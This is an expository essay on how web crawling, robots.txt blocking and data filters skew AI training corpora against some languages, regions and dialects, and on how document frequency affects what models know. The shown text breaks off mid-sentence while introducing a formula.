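Many sites in poorer countries use .com too. In Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026), an engineer examined a list of sites from the Arabic-speaking world and found that only about 15% had a country ending. Some of those endings were misleading, because several sites used Montenegro's .me, a common abbreviation for the Middle East, and television channels used Tuvalu's .tv. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technologies websites use, finds English on 67.5% of the .com sites whose language it knows, so about a third are in other languages.

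So the table undercounts Africa, but the gap is probably too large for .com to explain all of it. For Africa to have 19% of all pages, about a third of the pages in the table's last two rows would have to be African. The table also does not show who wrote a page, since a foreign charity can publish under .ke.

The African share has grown, from 0.24% in 2016 to 0.61% in 2026. Part of the unevenness in between came from a faulty setting that, according to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*, shut out sites with 23 domain endings from September 2022 to October 2023. These included Britain's co.uk, South Africa's co.za, Brazil's com.br, Mexico's com.mx and Turkey's com.tr. Brazil's share of pages fell from 1.40% in 2021 to 0.49% in 2023, then returned to 1.41% in 2024. Crawls from those 13 months are still in the archive, and a developer who relied heavily on them would unintentionally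 get much less Brazilian text.

Outsiders would struggle to notice a gap in a crawl because they rarely have a full list of the sites that exist. Sommese, van Rijswijk-Deij and Jonker (2023) explain in *This Is a Local Domain* that getting the lists of domain names registered under country endings is laborious and sometimes impossible for researchers. As a result, surveys of the web often leave out much of the local web in those countries.

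### Languages with many speakers and few pages

The official language table for the August 2026 crawl, as quoted in Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, gives 122 languages less than 0.1% each. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. Kashmiri, Cherokee and Swati all round to 0.0000%, the same as the extinct languages Gothic and Sumerian. (The total of 1.7 billion native speakers is a rough estimate by an automated research tool, which found sources for only a few of the speaker counts.)

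In a crawl the size of October 2026's, those percentages would amount to about 270,000 pages in Gujarati, or one for every 240 native speakers, and 100,000 in Amharic, or one for every 350. English makes up nearly half of the crawl and would have about a billion pages, or one for every 1.5 speakers, even counting people who speak it as a second language.

These are percentages of pages, not words, so a long article in Amharic counts the same as a short English product page. Common Crawl uses Compact Language Detector 2 to identify up to three languages on each ordinary web page, but the official table uses only the first one listed. An English page with a few paragraphs of Gujarati therefore adds nothing to the Gujarati total. Since models learn from words, a language's share of the words in a corpus could be quite different from its share of pages, even before any filtering.

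The program recognizes only 160 languages, so thousands of others cannot appear in the table. It also makes mistakes, discussed further in the next section, that matter more for small languages.

### How much of the web is English?

W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, the source of the most widely quoted estimate, puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, regards this as badly wrong and estimates that English makes up 19% to 26% of web pages.

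Much of the disagreement is about what to count. According to OBDILCI's *English@Web*, W3Techs assigns each website one language, based on its home page. W3Techs would therefore count a company site in English and eight other languages as one English website, while OBDILCI counts all nine versions.

Suppose there are ten websites. Five have home pages in English, and the other five are each in a single other language. Two of the English sites also offer translations into eight languages each, which makes 26 language versions in total, five of them English. The English share of this web can correctly be given as 50%, counting home pages, or 19%, counting language versions.

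Neither figure measures how much of the text is English. If each site has 500 pages in its main language and 50 in each translation, 2,500 of the 5,800 pages (43%) are in English. Translations are often shorter than the original, so this could make a large difference on the real web.

OBDILCI reports that 20.13% of web pages are in English, but this figure seems closer to English's share of language versions. In the June 2026 results of OBDILCI's *Main Project 2*, which examined the million most visited websites, 67.52% of sites had an English version and the average site had 3.41 versions. Dividing the first number by the second gives 19.8%, very close to the reported figure. This calculation gives a two-page translation the same weight as the full site it came from.

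OBDILCI makes several other criticisms of W3Techs. Many non-English sites have some English on their home pages, such as buttons or a summary, which could mislead a language detector. Broken sites often display an error message in English, which OBDILCI thinks could inflate the English count by around 10%. It also argues that popular sites are more likely to be in English than the rest of the web.

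W3Techs' own data only partly support that last argument. *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) lists English as the content language of 59.8% of the top thousand sites but only 47.8% of the top million. The figure for all sites is 49.7%, so sites outside the top million appear slightly more likely to be in English than those inside it.

OBDILCI's measurement also has weaknesses. Its program failed to process 46.92% of the websites because they were unreachable, blocked it, or had text whose language it could not identify. OBDILCI also extrapolated to count all the language versions of multilingual sites. It tested a wide range of values for that adjustment and found that English's share stayed between 20% and 27%, which suggests that the adjustment alone does not explain the gap with W3Techs. The result could still be wrong if the unprocessed sites differ from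 the rest.

OBDILCI also uses a separate model to estimate language use across the whole web. The table compares both sets of estimates from OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) with W3Techs' count.

| Language | W3Techs, websites | OBDILCI, measured on the top million sites | OBDILCI, modelled for the whole web |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 21.77% | 20.08% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 6.36% | 7.70% |
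| Chinese | 1.3% | 2.77% | 19.04% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 1.60% | 3.65% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | 0.33% | 1.48% |

OBDILCI treats the agreement between its two figures for English as confirmation. That seems too generous, because the same two methods differ sevenfold on Chinese. OBDILCI attributes the difference to its list of popular sites, which favours Western countries. This explanation is plausible, but it means the measurement provides little information about the languages for which the model differs most from W3Techs.

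The argument for the higher Chinese figure rests partly on the number of users. OBDILCI says that a language's share of content is usually between half and twice its share of internet users, as if supply followed demand, and on this basis calls W3Techs' figures for Chinese and Hindi implausible. But as the previous section showed, people in some groups go online and publish very little, so content need not follow users closely. If OBDILCI's model assumes that content follows users, its results cannot be evidence that it does.

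W3Techs' figure for Chinese looks low, though. The web-data company Dataprovider's undated *What languages does the web speak?* also counts sites by primary language. It agrees with W3Techs on English, at 51%, but puts Chinese at roughly 10%. The English counts therefore seem to depend mostly on how researchers treat translations, while the Chinese counts seem to depend also on which websites researchers can see.

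### Why the crawl is a separate question

A developer who trains on Common Crawl gets only the pages that Common Crawl saved, and nearly half of those are in English. If about half of the web is also in English, the crawl has roughly preserved the balance. If OBDILCI is right that English makes up about a fifth of the web, the crawl has more than doubled English's share. This comparison is loose, because OBDILCI's figure is based on versions and the crawl's is based on pages.

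The dispute therefore affects how much of the skew we should blame on the crawler, but not how much English a developer downloads. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a sample from a 2025 crawl with the million most popular websites among users of Google's Chrome browser. The crawl had more German pages and fewer adult ones, but otherwise closely resembled the popular sites, about half of which were in English. This shows only that the crawl is similar to the sites popular with Chrome users, and few people in mainland China use Chrome.

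Nobody has a complete copy of the web to compare the crawl with. Common Crawl's engineer told the Mozilla Foundation, "Every year I keep losing faith in my understanding of the web."

### What happens when websites block crawlers

The mix of pages is also changing because website owners are blocking crawlers. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that owners could use robots.txt to block its crawler, GPTBot, and many soon did. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies that found crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

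*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three open training corpora, all derived from Common Crawl. It used an archive of old web pages to trace each site's robots.txt file and terms of service back to 2016. The share of tokens in the corpora that came from sites fully blocking at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the study rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%.

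These figures overstate what any one organization lost, because a site counted as restricted if it blocked any crawler on the list. In the largest sites of the C4 corpus, OpenAI's crawlers could not collect 25.9% of the tokens, Common Crawl's could not collect 13.3%, and Meta's could not collect 4.1%. Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt, and 45% of C4 came from sites whose terms restrict crawling, but most crawlers do not read those terms.

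The change was largest among news sites, where nearly 45% of the tokens from the largest sites came from publishers that fully blocked a crawler in April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that obey robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media and towards the websites of shops and other organizations. That would add to the already large share of commercial writing on the web.

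Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in September 2025. They downloaded robots.txt files from the million most visited websites, of which 10.6% blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl. A quarter of the top thousand sites blocked GPTBot. Only 4% of shopping sites did, compared with 9% of education sites.

They then looked at 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. The ratings are one organization's judgements, but the differences were large:

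| Type of news outlet | Share that blocked GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Reliable outlets may block more crawlers because they have more to sell. Several, including the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block other companies' crawlers. A developer that can pay for licenses can therefore collect some news that others can't.

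It is less clear how far blocking has already changed the text models learn from. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that in FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. The share from strongly partisan sites, classified separately by which American voters shared their links on Twitter, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They did not claim that blocking caused these changes. The comparison starts three years before OpenAI's announcement, and changes in what people published or in how Common Crawl chose pages could have had the same effect.

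Other evidence suggests that the damage to models' general abilities has been small. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb with a classifier for educational quality, and the share of text that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper which found that obeying robots.txt barely affected models' general knowledge, though Common Crawl has an interest in that conclusion. A model could still lose reliable reporting on particular places while keeping its general knowledge.

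Blocking may slightly reduce the dominance of large Western publishers, but this does little for people with little presence online. If it removed a tenth of all other pages, Amharic's share of the crawl would rise from 0.0046% to 0.0051% without adding any Amharic pages. Blocking is a risk for a small language because its text comes from very few sites. If two newspapers supplied half the text in a language and both blocked Common Crawl, future crawls would lose half of that language's text, while the worldwide figures would barely change.

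Robots.txt is also only the part of the problem that outsiders can easily see. In *Preserving Humanity's Knowledge and Making It Accessible*, Stanford HAI's announcement of a Common Crawl seminar, Common Crawl lists legal demands and "bot defenses" as two further barriers, neither of which the public can see. OBDILCI's crawler met resistance at 16.33% of the popular sites it tried in 2026, well above the 9.5% of sites that disallowed Common Crawl in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, although the two studies used different lists of sites and different crawlers.

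## Whose writing do the filters remove?

The filters that discard most of a crawl use only a page's text, not information about its author. They can still remove some people's writing more often than others', because people differ in how much they write, which words they use and how closely their prose resembles an encyclopedia's.

### How the main kinds of filter work

The simplest filter is a *word blocklist*, a list of mostly sexual or offensive words. Developers discard every page that contains any of them. Google applied one to Common Crawl to build C4, a widely used corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the C4 list on samples of Common Crawl in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, and "sex" and "nude" were among the five most frequent matches. Because a blocklist matches words regardless of context, a leaflet on contraception that contains "sex" would fail this filter just as a pornographic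 page would.

Other filters apply rules about length, symbols and repetition. DeepMind published an influential set in 2021 with its language model Gopher. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested a copy of these rules on pages from 10.3 million websites:

| What the Gopher rules require | Pages that fail |
|---|---|
| Between 50 and 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Little repetition of phrases or lines | 13.4% |
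| At least two of the words *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | 9.7% |
| A letter in more than 80% of the words | 3.5% |
| Fewer than 30% of lines ending in an ellipsis | 1.1% |
| An average word length of 3 to 10 characters | 0.9% |
| Few hash signs and ellipses | 0.1% |
| Fewer than 90% of lines starting with a bullet point | Under 0.1% |

Some pages fail several rules. Together, the rules removed more than a quarter of the pages.

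Language identification software scores how likely each page is to be in a given language, and developers choose the cut-off. Using the fastText detector, the developers of Meta's LLaMA kept pages that scored at least 0.50 for English, while those of the RefinedWeb corpus required 0.65. An English page with several paragraphs of Hindi might score 0.6, which would be enough for LLaMA but not for RefinedWeb.

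The most selective filters are usually classifiers. The developer collects reference text that seems good, such as Wikipedia articles, along with a similar amount of ordinary web text, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. In a simple version, a page's score is

1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σw))

where b is a constant and Σw is the sum of the weights of the words on the page. Words that are more typical of the reference text get positive weights, and words more typical of ordinary web text get negative ones. The developer then keeps the pages with the highest scores, or keeps each page with a probability that rises with its score.

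In an invented example, b is −1 and the weights are 1.5 for "epidemic", 1.0 for "province", −0.8 for "my" and −1.2 for "kids". A real classifier has far more weights. A report on a measles outbreak that contains "epidemic" and "province" scores 0.82, while a parent's account of the same outbreak that contains "my" and "kids" scores 0.05. Neither score depends on whether the page is accurate.

Researchers can test only the filters that developers describe. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets, and found that recent reports tend to disclose less. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention how their developers filtered harmful text. The results below therefore come from open corpora and copies of published filters, and may not hold for the private filters used for leading commercial models.

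### The C4 blocklist and African American Language

African American Language (some researchers call it African American English) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some other people. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined whether the C4 blocklist removed more of it than of other English. They could not reliably identify each page's author, so they used an existing model that estimates a text's dialect. Its creators trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity.

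The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. It therefore kept 94% of the White-aligned documents and 58% of the African American English ones, a ratio of 1.6 for this step in the chain of selection described in the first section.

Even so, the blocklist explains only a small part of why C4 contains so little African American Language. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect model and found the variety in 0.07% of C4's documents with the blocklist and 0.11%, or about one in 900, without it. Most of the shortage must come from what people publish, what the crawler collects and what other filters remove, or from the model's failure to recognize the variety.

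It is hard to specify what the right share would be. Many speakers switch to mainstream English when they write for the public, and C4 includes pages from many countries. But the share also varies widely among the 12 open corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, including these:

| Corpus | Documents in African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
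| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

The lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the largest share, and FineWeb-Edu, which has one of the strictest filters, has the smallest. The corpora also differ in their sources, so the table does not isolate the effect of filtering. The most informative comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because developers made FineWeb-Edu by selecting educational pages from FineWeb. Its share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

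Much of the text in these counts does not seem to be African American Language. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with a background in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts from C4. Among texts that the dialect model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being African American Language, the annotators found features of it in 45%. Among those given a probability above 90%, they found such features in only 23%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

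The table may therefore overstate the amount of African American Language, although the model probably misses some real examples too. The 42% removal rate is also harder to interpret, because a page of song titles may contain a blocked word for reasons unrelated to how its author speaks.

Even when texts in filtered C4 did have features of the variety, the annotators thought 51% of them were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. About 12% of the documents that the model had picked out of filtered C4 also shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are an important part of Black culture, but they are a poor guide to how a patient would describe chest pain.

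The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts in filtered C4 to be inappropriate for a model to generate, and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. Both figures are weak evidence, because the annotators agreed little on which texts were inappropriate and no more than chance would predict on which reinforced stereotypes. They agreed much better on whether a native speaker had written a text. Both rates were higher in the unfiltered version, so the blocklist did some of what Google intended. Filtering also changed the mix of grammar. Leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but became far less prominent afterwards.

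Deas and colleagues tested 16 model-based filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They compared documents in African American Language with an equal number in White mainstream English, all from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to African American Language, which makes them more likely to remove it. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising given how few of Wikipedia's American editors are Black. The African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average. This may explain part of the difference in scores, since Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages score higher on almost every filter they tested.

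Eleven of the 16 filters were also more likely to keep African American Language from transcripts of natural conversation than from song lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts are on the web, so there is little of this text for the filters to keep. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### How a choice of reference text becomes a choice of authors

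For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a quality classifier to prefer text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. As an earlier section showed, educated people are overrepresented among Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022) rebuilt this classifier and used it to score articles from high school newspapers across the United States. School newspapers suit this test because their writers are close in age and work in the same genre, and each school's ZIP code can be linked to data about the surrounding area.

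The classifier was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not agree with other plausible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim. The study does not show that the classifier responds to wealth itself, because larger and richer schools may cover different subjects or have more help with editing, and the classifier could be responding to either.

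Lucy and colleagues extended this approach to adults by using the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves. They took these pages from 24 Common Crawl snapshots and paired each with another page from the same site. Software then identified each site's topic and location, whether it belonged to a person or an organization, and any roles a person claimed, such as "teacher" or "mother". The researchers scored the paired pages with ten filters and examined which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top 10%, and which would be lost if a developer removed only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to group, it would keep or remove 10% of every group.

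The table shows the results for three classifiers that differ only in their reference text.

| Reference text | Roles kept most often in the top 10% | Roles removed most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%), conductor (32%) | Wedding planner (21%), home inspector (20%), "momma" (20%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%), game designer (39%), data scientist (35%) | Home inspector (31%), residential specialist (27%), realtor (26%) |
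| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%), co-writer (30%) | Quilter (25%), home inspector (24%), crafter (24%) |

The filters score the writing of game developers higher than the writing of mothers because of the subjects that the reference text covers. Nobody at an AI company decided that one group's writing was worth more. Reddit users link to many pages about software and games, so a classifier trained on those pages gives high scores to writing about those subjects. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians but does not publish personal accounts of family life.

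These are the most extreme of 780 roles, and most of the differences were much smaller. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five model-based quality filters, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounted for at most about 5% of the variation. Salary was not significantly related to scores on four of the five filters. Topic, region, page length and type of author together explained 12% of the variation in the GPT-3-style classifier's scores, and less for the other quality classifiers.

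Nearly every filter removed a larger share of organizations' pages than of individuals'. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can afford professional editing. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Many organizations' websites are shops whose pages are short, repetitive and full of product codes. The same rules removed 21% of pages from medical sites, compared with 47% from fashion sites.

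The effect of a filter's preference also depends heavily on the cut-off. Removing the 10% of pages that the GPT-3-style classifier scores lowest leaves 91% of individuals' pages and 90% of organizations'. Using the same scores to keep only the top 10% leaves 15% and 8%, so an individual's page is nearly twice as likely to be kept as an organization's. Developers who discard most of their pages, or who repeat the highest-scoring ones as the Olmo team did, will therefore amplify preferences that have little effect under a lenient filter.

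Filters also affect who is mentioned in the text that remains. Stranisci and Hardmeier found about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, in each of five samples of English pages from Common Crawl, and measured how many each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
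|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier that prefers Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Classifier that prefers pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, partly because many of the women it affected were pornographic actors. The two quality classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of men. Because the classifiers remove far more text than the blocklist, using all three could raise women's share of mentions above its level in the unfiltered pages. The test included only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and it did not measure who wrote the pages.

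### English from outside the main English-speaking countries

Many people write in English online in countries where most people speak another language. Lucy and colleagues identified the country of 6.5 million English-language websites, with an estimated accuracy of 91%. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia and 29% from Northern Africa, compared with 26% from both Northern America and Northern Europe. These differences are small. Pages from Northern Europe survived at 1.07 times the rate of pages from Eastern Asia (74% versus 69%), well below the ratio of 1.33 assumed for filtering in the first section's invented example.

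Language detectors showed a larger relative gap. Compact Language Detector 2, the program that Common Crawl uses, was 2.4 times as likely to reject an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. It rejected about 5% of pages overall, so the great majority of Eastern Asian pages still passed.

Lucy and colleagues found two main reasons for the gap. The first is that detectors can mistake English for another language when it contains many names of local people, places or products. *CommonLID* (2026), a Common Crawl blog post about detection errors, cites an English reference to an article on how Nigeria's states got their names. One detector labelled it Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, presumably because of the author's Nigerian name. The second reason is that many pages really are multilingual. A clinic in Taipei might publish each notice in Chinese and English, and a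 filter that scores the page as a whole could discard both versions.

Subject matter also contributes, because 29% of the Eastern Asian websites were about industrial equipment and similar products, which score badly everywhere. But after the researchers accounted for topic, page length and type of author, Asian pages still had the lowest scores of any region on all four language detectors. The study probably understates the problem, because it first dropped every page that fastText scored at 0.5 or below for English.

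The quality classifiers showed no comparable preference for rich or English-speaking countries. In the study's statistical model, a page from the United States would score slightly lower on the GPT-3-style classifier than a page from Africa with the same topic, length and type of author. The researchers also found no reliable link between a country's GDP and its filter scores once they excluded China, an outlier. But the African websites in this comparison had already passed earlier stages of selection, since their owners were online, published in English and had a site that the crawler found.

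### Detecting smaller languages

A corpus for a multilingual model needs a language detector that works in every language it covers. Developers usually test detectors on clean text, such as professional translations, which looks unlike a forum post or a menu. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from real web text. More than 80 volunteers, mostly researchers who speak the languages, labelled 373,230 lines in 109 languages.

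The table compares four of the eight detectors tested. The F1 score combines how much of a language's text a detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns that language. A perfect score is 100. Each detector's score is an average across the languages it supports, with every language counting equally.

| Detector | Score on clean text | Score on web text | Languages supported in the web test |
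|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 of 109 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 of 109 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 of 109 |
| Compact Language Detector 2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 of 109 |

The two tests include different languages, so messy web text is not the only cause of the drop. Compact Language Detector 2 scores best on web text partly because it does not support many of the harder languages. If unsupported languages count as zero, its score falls to 49.5 and GlotLID comes first with 60.4.

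Large language models did not solve the problem either. On a sample from all the tests, GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID.

Language detection errors affect small languages most because other languages have so many more pages. In a comparison covering 1,351 languages, the detector GlotLID mislabeled an average of 0.006% of the text in other languages as a given language. In a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, that rate would produce about 130,000 false matches. If the language had 10,000 real pages and the detector found them all, only 7% of the pages with its label would be in that language. This estimate holds only if the detector makes errors on web pages at the same rate as in the test. The percentage would be higher for languages with their own script, such as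 Amharic, and lower for those that resemble a larger language.

A developer can remove many of these false matches by raising the cut-off, but this also discards real pages with low scores. The pages that remain may be unrepresentative too. For most of the languages that only the largest detectors cover, the main training data is religious text, especially the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID tends to select religious text from the web. A detector trained on scripture in a language could plausibly miss a vaccine leaflet in the same language.

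The detectors may perform worse than these scores suggest. Volunteers could not search billions of random pages for a rare language, so the researchers used existing detectors to find candidate pages for them to label. Text that every detector misses therefore had little chance of entering the test. Some volunteers could label very little because the detectors had found so few documents in their language.

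### What filtering gains and what it costs

Developers filter web text because it makes models better. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained small English models, with 1.4 billion parameters each, on different selections from a pool of web pages that had already been deduplicated and filtered with basic rules. A model trained on random pages averaged 39.8% across 23 tests, while one trained on the pages a quality classifier scored highest averaged 42.3%. On factual knowledge, the classifier raised the score from 34.2% to 38.9%.

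More filtering does not always help. A 2021 study by Gao, cited by Lucy and colleagues, found that discarding too much text with one quality classifier made models worse at some tasks. Quality classifiers are also poor at removing harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the classifier that prefers pages linked from Reddit removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

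Badoni and colleagues also tested whether a site's position in the network of links could help to choose pages. They used a measure called *betweenness centrality*, which differs from the harmonic centrality that Common Crawl uses to rank sites. It is

c(v) = Σ σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t), added up over all pairs of other sites s and t

where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t and σ(s,t|v) is the number of those that pass through site v. A site that connects otherwise separate parts of the web scores high, and one at the end of a single link scores zero. Facebook and Wikipedia were among the most central sites. The most peripheral included a personal writing blog, a small site with travel-health advice and workshop material on sex education.

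| Pages used for training | Average score | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% | 34.2% |
| Central sites only | – | 33.9% |
| Peripheral sites only | – | 35.4% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Chosen by quality classifier | 42.3% | 38.9% |
| Half central, half peripheral, with quality classifier | 43.8% | 39.7% |

Training on peripheral sites improved factual knowledge slightly and training on central sites did not, which suggests that a corpus loses useful text when it favours well-connected sites. But the quality classifier improved factual knowledge much more, and combining it with the mix of sites worked best. These results support filtering within both kinds of site rather than abandoning filters. They are weaker evidence about underrepresented people, because a peripheral site may belong to a financial technology company as easily as to a rural clinic.

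The usual tests may also miss the harm done by a filter. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this in models that match images with captions. They trained some models only on images with English captions, a common practice at the time, and others on images from the whole web with all captions translated into English. Each model trained on the same number of image-caption pairs.

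| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects (ImageNet) | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for an image (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Recognizing landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Recognizing household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |

The first two tests are the standard ones in the field, and most of their images come from Western countries. A developer who relied on them would conclude that the English filter was an improvement. But on the household images, which are labeled with each family's income, models trained only on English captions recognized 62.4% of items in the richest homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on the translated global data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. On a separate test of concepts from five language communities, the global data helped with images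 from Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese speakers but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili speakers.

These results concern images and a filter for English, so they do not show how much is lost by filtering with a text classifier. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that in a later stage of training for models that handle images and text, keeping a broad range of data worked better than filtering it aggressively.

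Pouget and colleagues also found that they could avoid much of the trade-off by training models on the translated global data first and switching to English captions near the end. These models matched the English-only ones on ImageNet and recognized more of the world's landmarks. Models that started with English captions and then switched to the global data never fully caught up on the global tests.

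## Does the skew of the corpus explain what models know and which opinions they express?

After crawling and filtering, a corpus has far more text about some people and places than about others. This doesn't necessarily limit what a model knows, because a few good pages might be enough for it to learn a fact. Researchers have good evidence on how the amount of text about a subject affects what models know about it, but much weaker evidence on how it affects the opinions models express.

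### How training favours common text

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on each token, called the *loss*, is

−ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers adjust the model to reduce the total loss across the corpus, so a phrase that appears a thousand times as often has a thousand times the weight.

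If a stock phrase appears a million times in a corpus and the model already gives the correct ending a probability of 90%, raising this to 90.1% would cut the total loss by about 1,100. If a fact about a district hospital appears 100 times and the model gives it a probability of 1%, learning the fact well enough to raise this to 90% would cut the total loss by only 450.

A model with unlimited capacity could learn both common and rare facts. Real models store what they learn in a fixed number of adjustable values, called parameters, so they tend to learn rare facts less well. The same reasoning applies to dialects and beliefs that seldom appear in the corpus.

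A minority view can also disappear from a model's answers after the model has learned it. Suppose 70% of the texts on a subject take one side and 30% take the other, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. About three in ten answers will give the minority view if the software picks them at random according to their probabilities, but none will if it always picks the most likely answer. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*, where zero means always choosing the most likely token. A model's answers can therefore be more one-sided than its corpus, and a user cannot detect this from a single answer.

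### More documents, more correct answers

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used trivia questions to test the link between frequency and accuracy. For a question about which city the poet Dante was born in, for example, they used software to count the documents in a corpus that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough. Of 300 such documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the count was about ten and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

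Counting the documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well, and no longer predicted it among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both. This matters for communities that appear in a corpus mainly because outsiders write about them. A thousand news stories about floods in a district would probably do little to help a model identify which clinic there treats tuberculosis.

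These results are correlations, and questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves. Human raters were most accurate on those questions, but they had the relevant article to read, so their accuracy shows only that the questions were easy to understand.

Kandpal and colleagues therefore tested the effect of removing relevant documents from the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the filtered web corpus described in the previous section. They then grouped questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on what was left. The new model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, about as badly as the first model did on questions that had few to begin with. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and shortened the training,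 which may explain a little of the drop, but the experiment is good evidence that documents about a fact cause a model to learn it.

Adding more web text of the same kind would not change much, because the same facts are rare across corpora. In each of five corpora, Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had, and the rankings were very similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

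Newer and larger models know more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked whether each reference was real, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The researchers could not see the models' training data, so they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, as a substitute. For 16 models of known size, the results roughly fit the formula

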